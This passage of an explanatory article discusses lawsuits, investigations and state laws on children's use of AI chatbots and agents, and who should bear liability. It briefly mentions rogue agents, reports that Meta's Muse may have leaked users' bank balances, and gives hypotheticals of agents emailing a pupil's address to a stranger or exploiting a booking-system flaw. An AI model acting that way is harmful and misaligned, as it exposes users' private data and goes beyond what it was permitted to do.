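No court has ruled on these allegations, which mainly concern conversation. *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the suits also cover OpenAI's recent trouble with rogue agents, which is a different problem from a child directing an agent. Florida had sued in June. Among other things, it wants a court to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from under-13s without a parent's consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

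The inquiry most relevant to minors' use of agents is into Meta's Muse, which Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced on 23 November that he was leading with several other states. It follows reports that the agent compiles profiles of its users and may have revealed some people's bank balances to others. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that Knudsen's office has formally demanded documents about minors who use Muse and how well its age checks work, and has given Meta 30 days to answer. The inquiry has made no findings, and Montana hasn't named the other states. If the documents become public, they could provide the first real figures on how many minors get past an agent's age limit.

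The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It is examining whether they broke the law it used against Apple and Amazon, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Investigation Into OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies* (2026). The agency hasn't identified the conduct it is examining, so it is unclear whether the inquiry covers children's use of agents.

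### Who should answer for a minor's agent

The first draft of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would have let injured people sue both developers and the companies that offer chatbots to users. If a chatbot had encouraged someone to harm herself and she did, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the harm unless the company proved otherwise. The final law removes developers' liability and the right to sue, leaving enforcement to the attorney general.

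The change matters when one company makes the model and another sells the agent. Suppose a start-up builds a homework agent on OpenAI's model, and the agent emails a pupil's address to a stranger. Holding the start-up responsible is reasonable, because it chose the agent's tools and permissions. But the start-up may have little money for damages, and it can't fix the model.

Neither version deals well with OpenClaw. Making developers liable might penalize volunteers who gave their code away. If operators are liable instead, there might be nobody to hold responsible when a teenager installs the program at home, because the teenager is both its operator and its user.

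Technology companies often emphasize parents' role. CCIA (2026), a trade association, pointed out in its objections to New York's bill that parents can already set time limits and block websites. But Newsom says parents "can't compete with the engineering". Parents can lock a tablet or remove a saved card, but OpenAI gives them no setting to block only purchases by ChatGPT Work.

App stores often know a child's age but not what an agent does on a website. California's AB 1043 therefore mainly requires app stores and operating systems to pass on a user's age bracket. Texas went further and passed a law that requires a parent's consent for each app a minor downloads and each purchase inside it. A federal judge blocked the law in December 2025 on free-speech grounds, and the state appealed. Even if Texas wins, the law wouldn't cover purchases an agent makes on a website, such as shoes from a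 resale site.

Minors can often cancel their contracts but can still face consequences for deliberate wrongdoing, as the Japanese teenagers did. It makes little sense, though, to blame a 10-year-old if she only asked for a swimming lesson and her agent exploited a flaw in the pool's booking system.

The fairest rule would hold each party responsible for the safeguard it controlled. The company would be responsible if it let an agent spend without asking an adult, the parent if she had turned that protection off, and the teenager if he knowingly used the agent to hurt someone. Adam's Law partly follows this division by requiring companies to build the controls and letting parents change them. But it doesn't settle who bears the loss when a parent loosens a setting she may not have understood.

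### Objections to compulsory age checks

To keep minors out, a company has to check adults' ages too. Some adults will have to hand over a document or a face scan, which others could steal. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' ID photos, some of which people had sent in to dispute an age decision. New York's law partly addresses this risk. Companies must offer at least one method that doesn't rely on government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to them. They must also normally delete the information as soon as the check is over, though users have to trust that they do.

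The free-speech objection is that people have a right to speak and read without proving who they are. Keith Fentonmiller's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (Techdirt, 2026) argues that the law should protect chatbots' output as it protects video games and social media. The article opposes a different proposal, on the accuracy of chatbots, but its reasoning applies here too. If courts agree, states will need strong reasons to restrict that output. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that AB 1709 would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences".

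In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. The decision concerned material that states can legally keep from minors, and very little of what a general-purpose agent reads or writes is of that kind.

These objections are strongest when a person wants to ask a question or read an answer. They are weaker when she wants an agent to pay for something, because a payment is a transaction and sellers already check ages for some goods. Messages are harder to classify, since an email is speech even if an agent drafted it. A state that required an adult's approval for a child's purchases would therefore have a better chance in court than one that required ID to chat. New York's ban on flattery may be harder to defend than either requirement.
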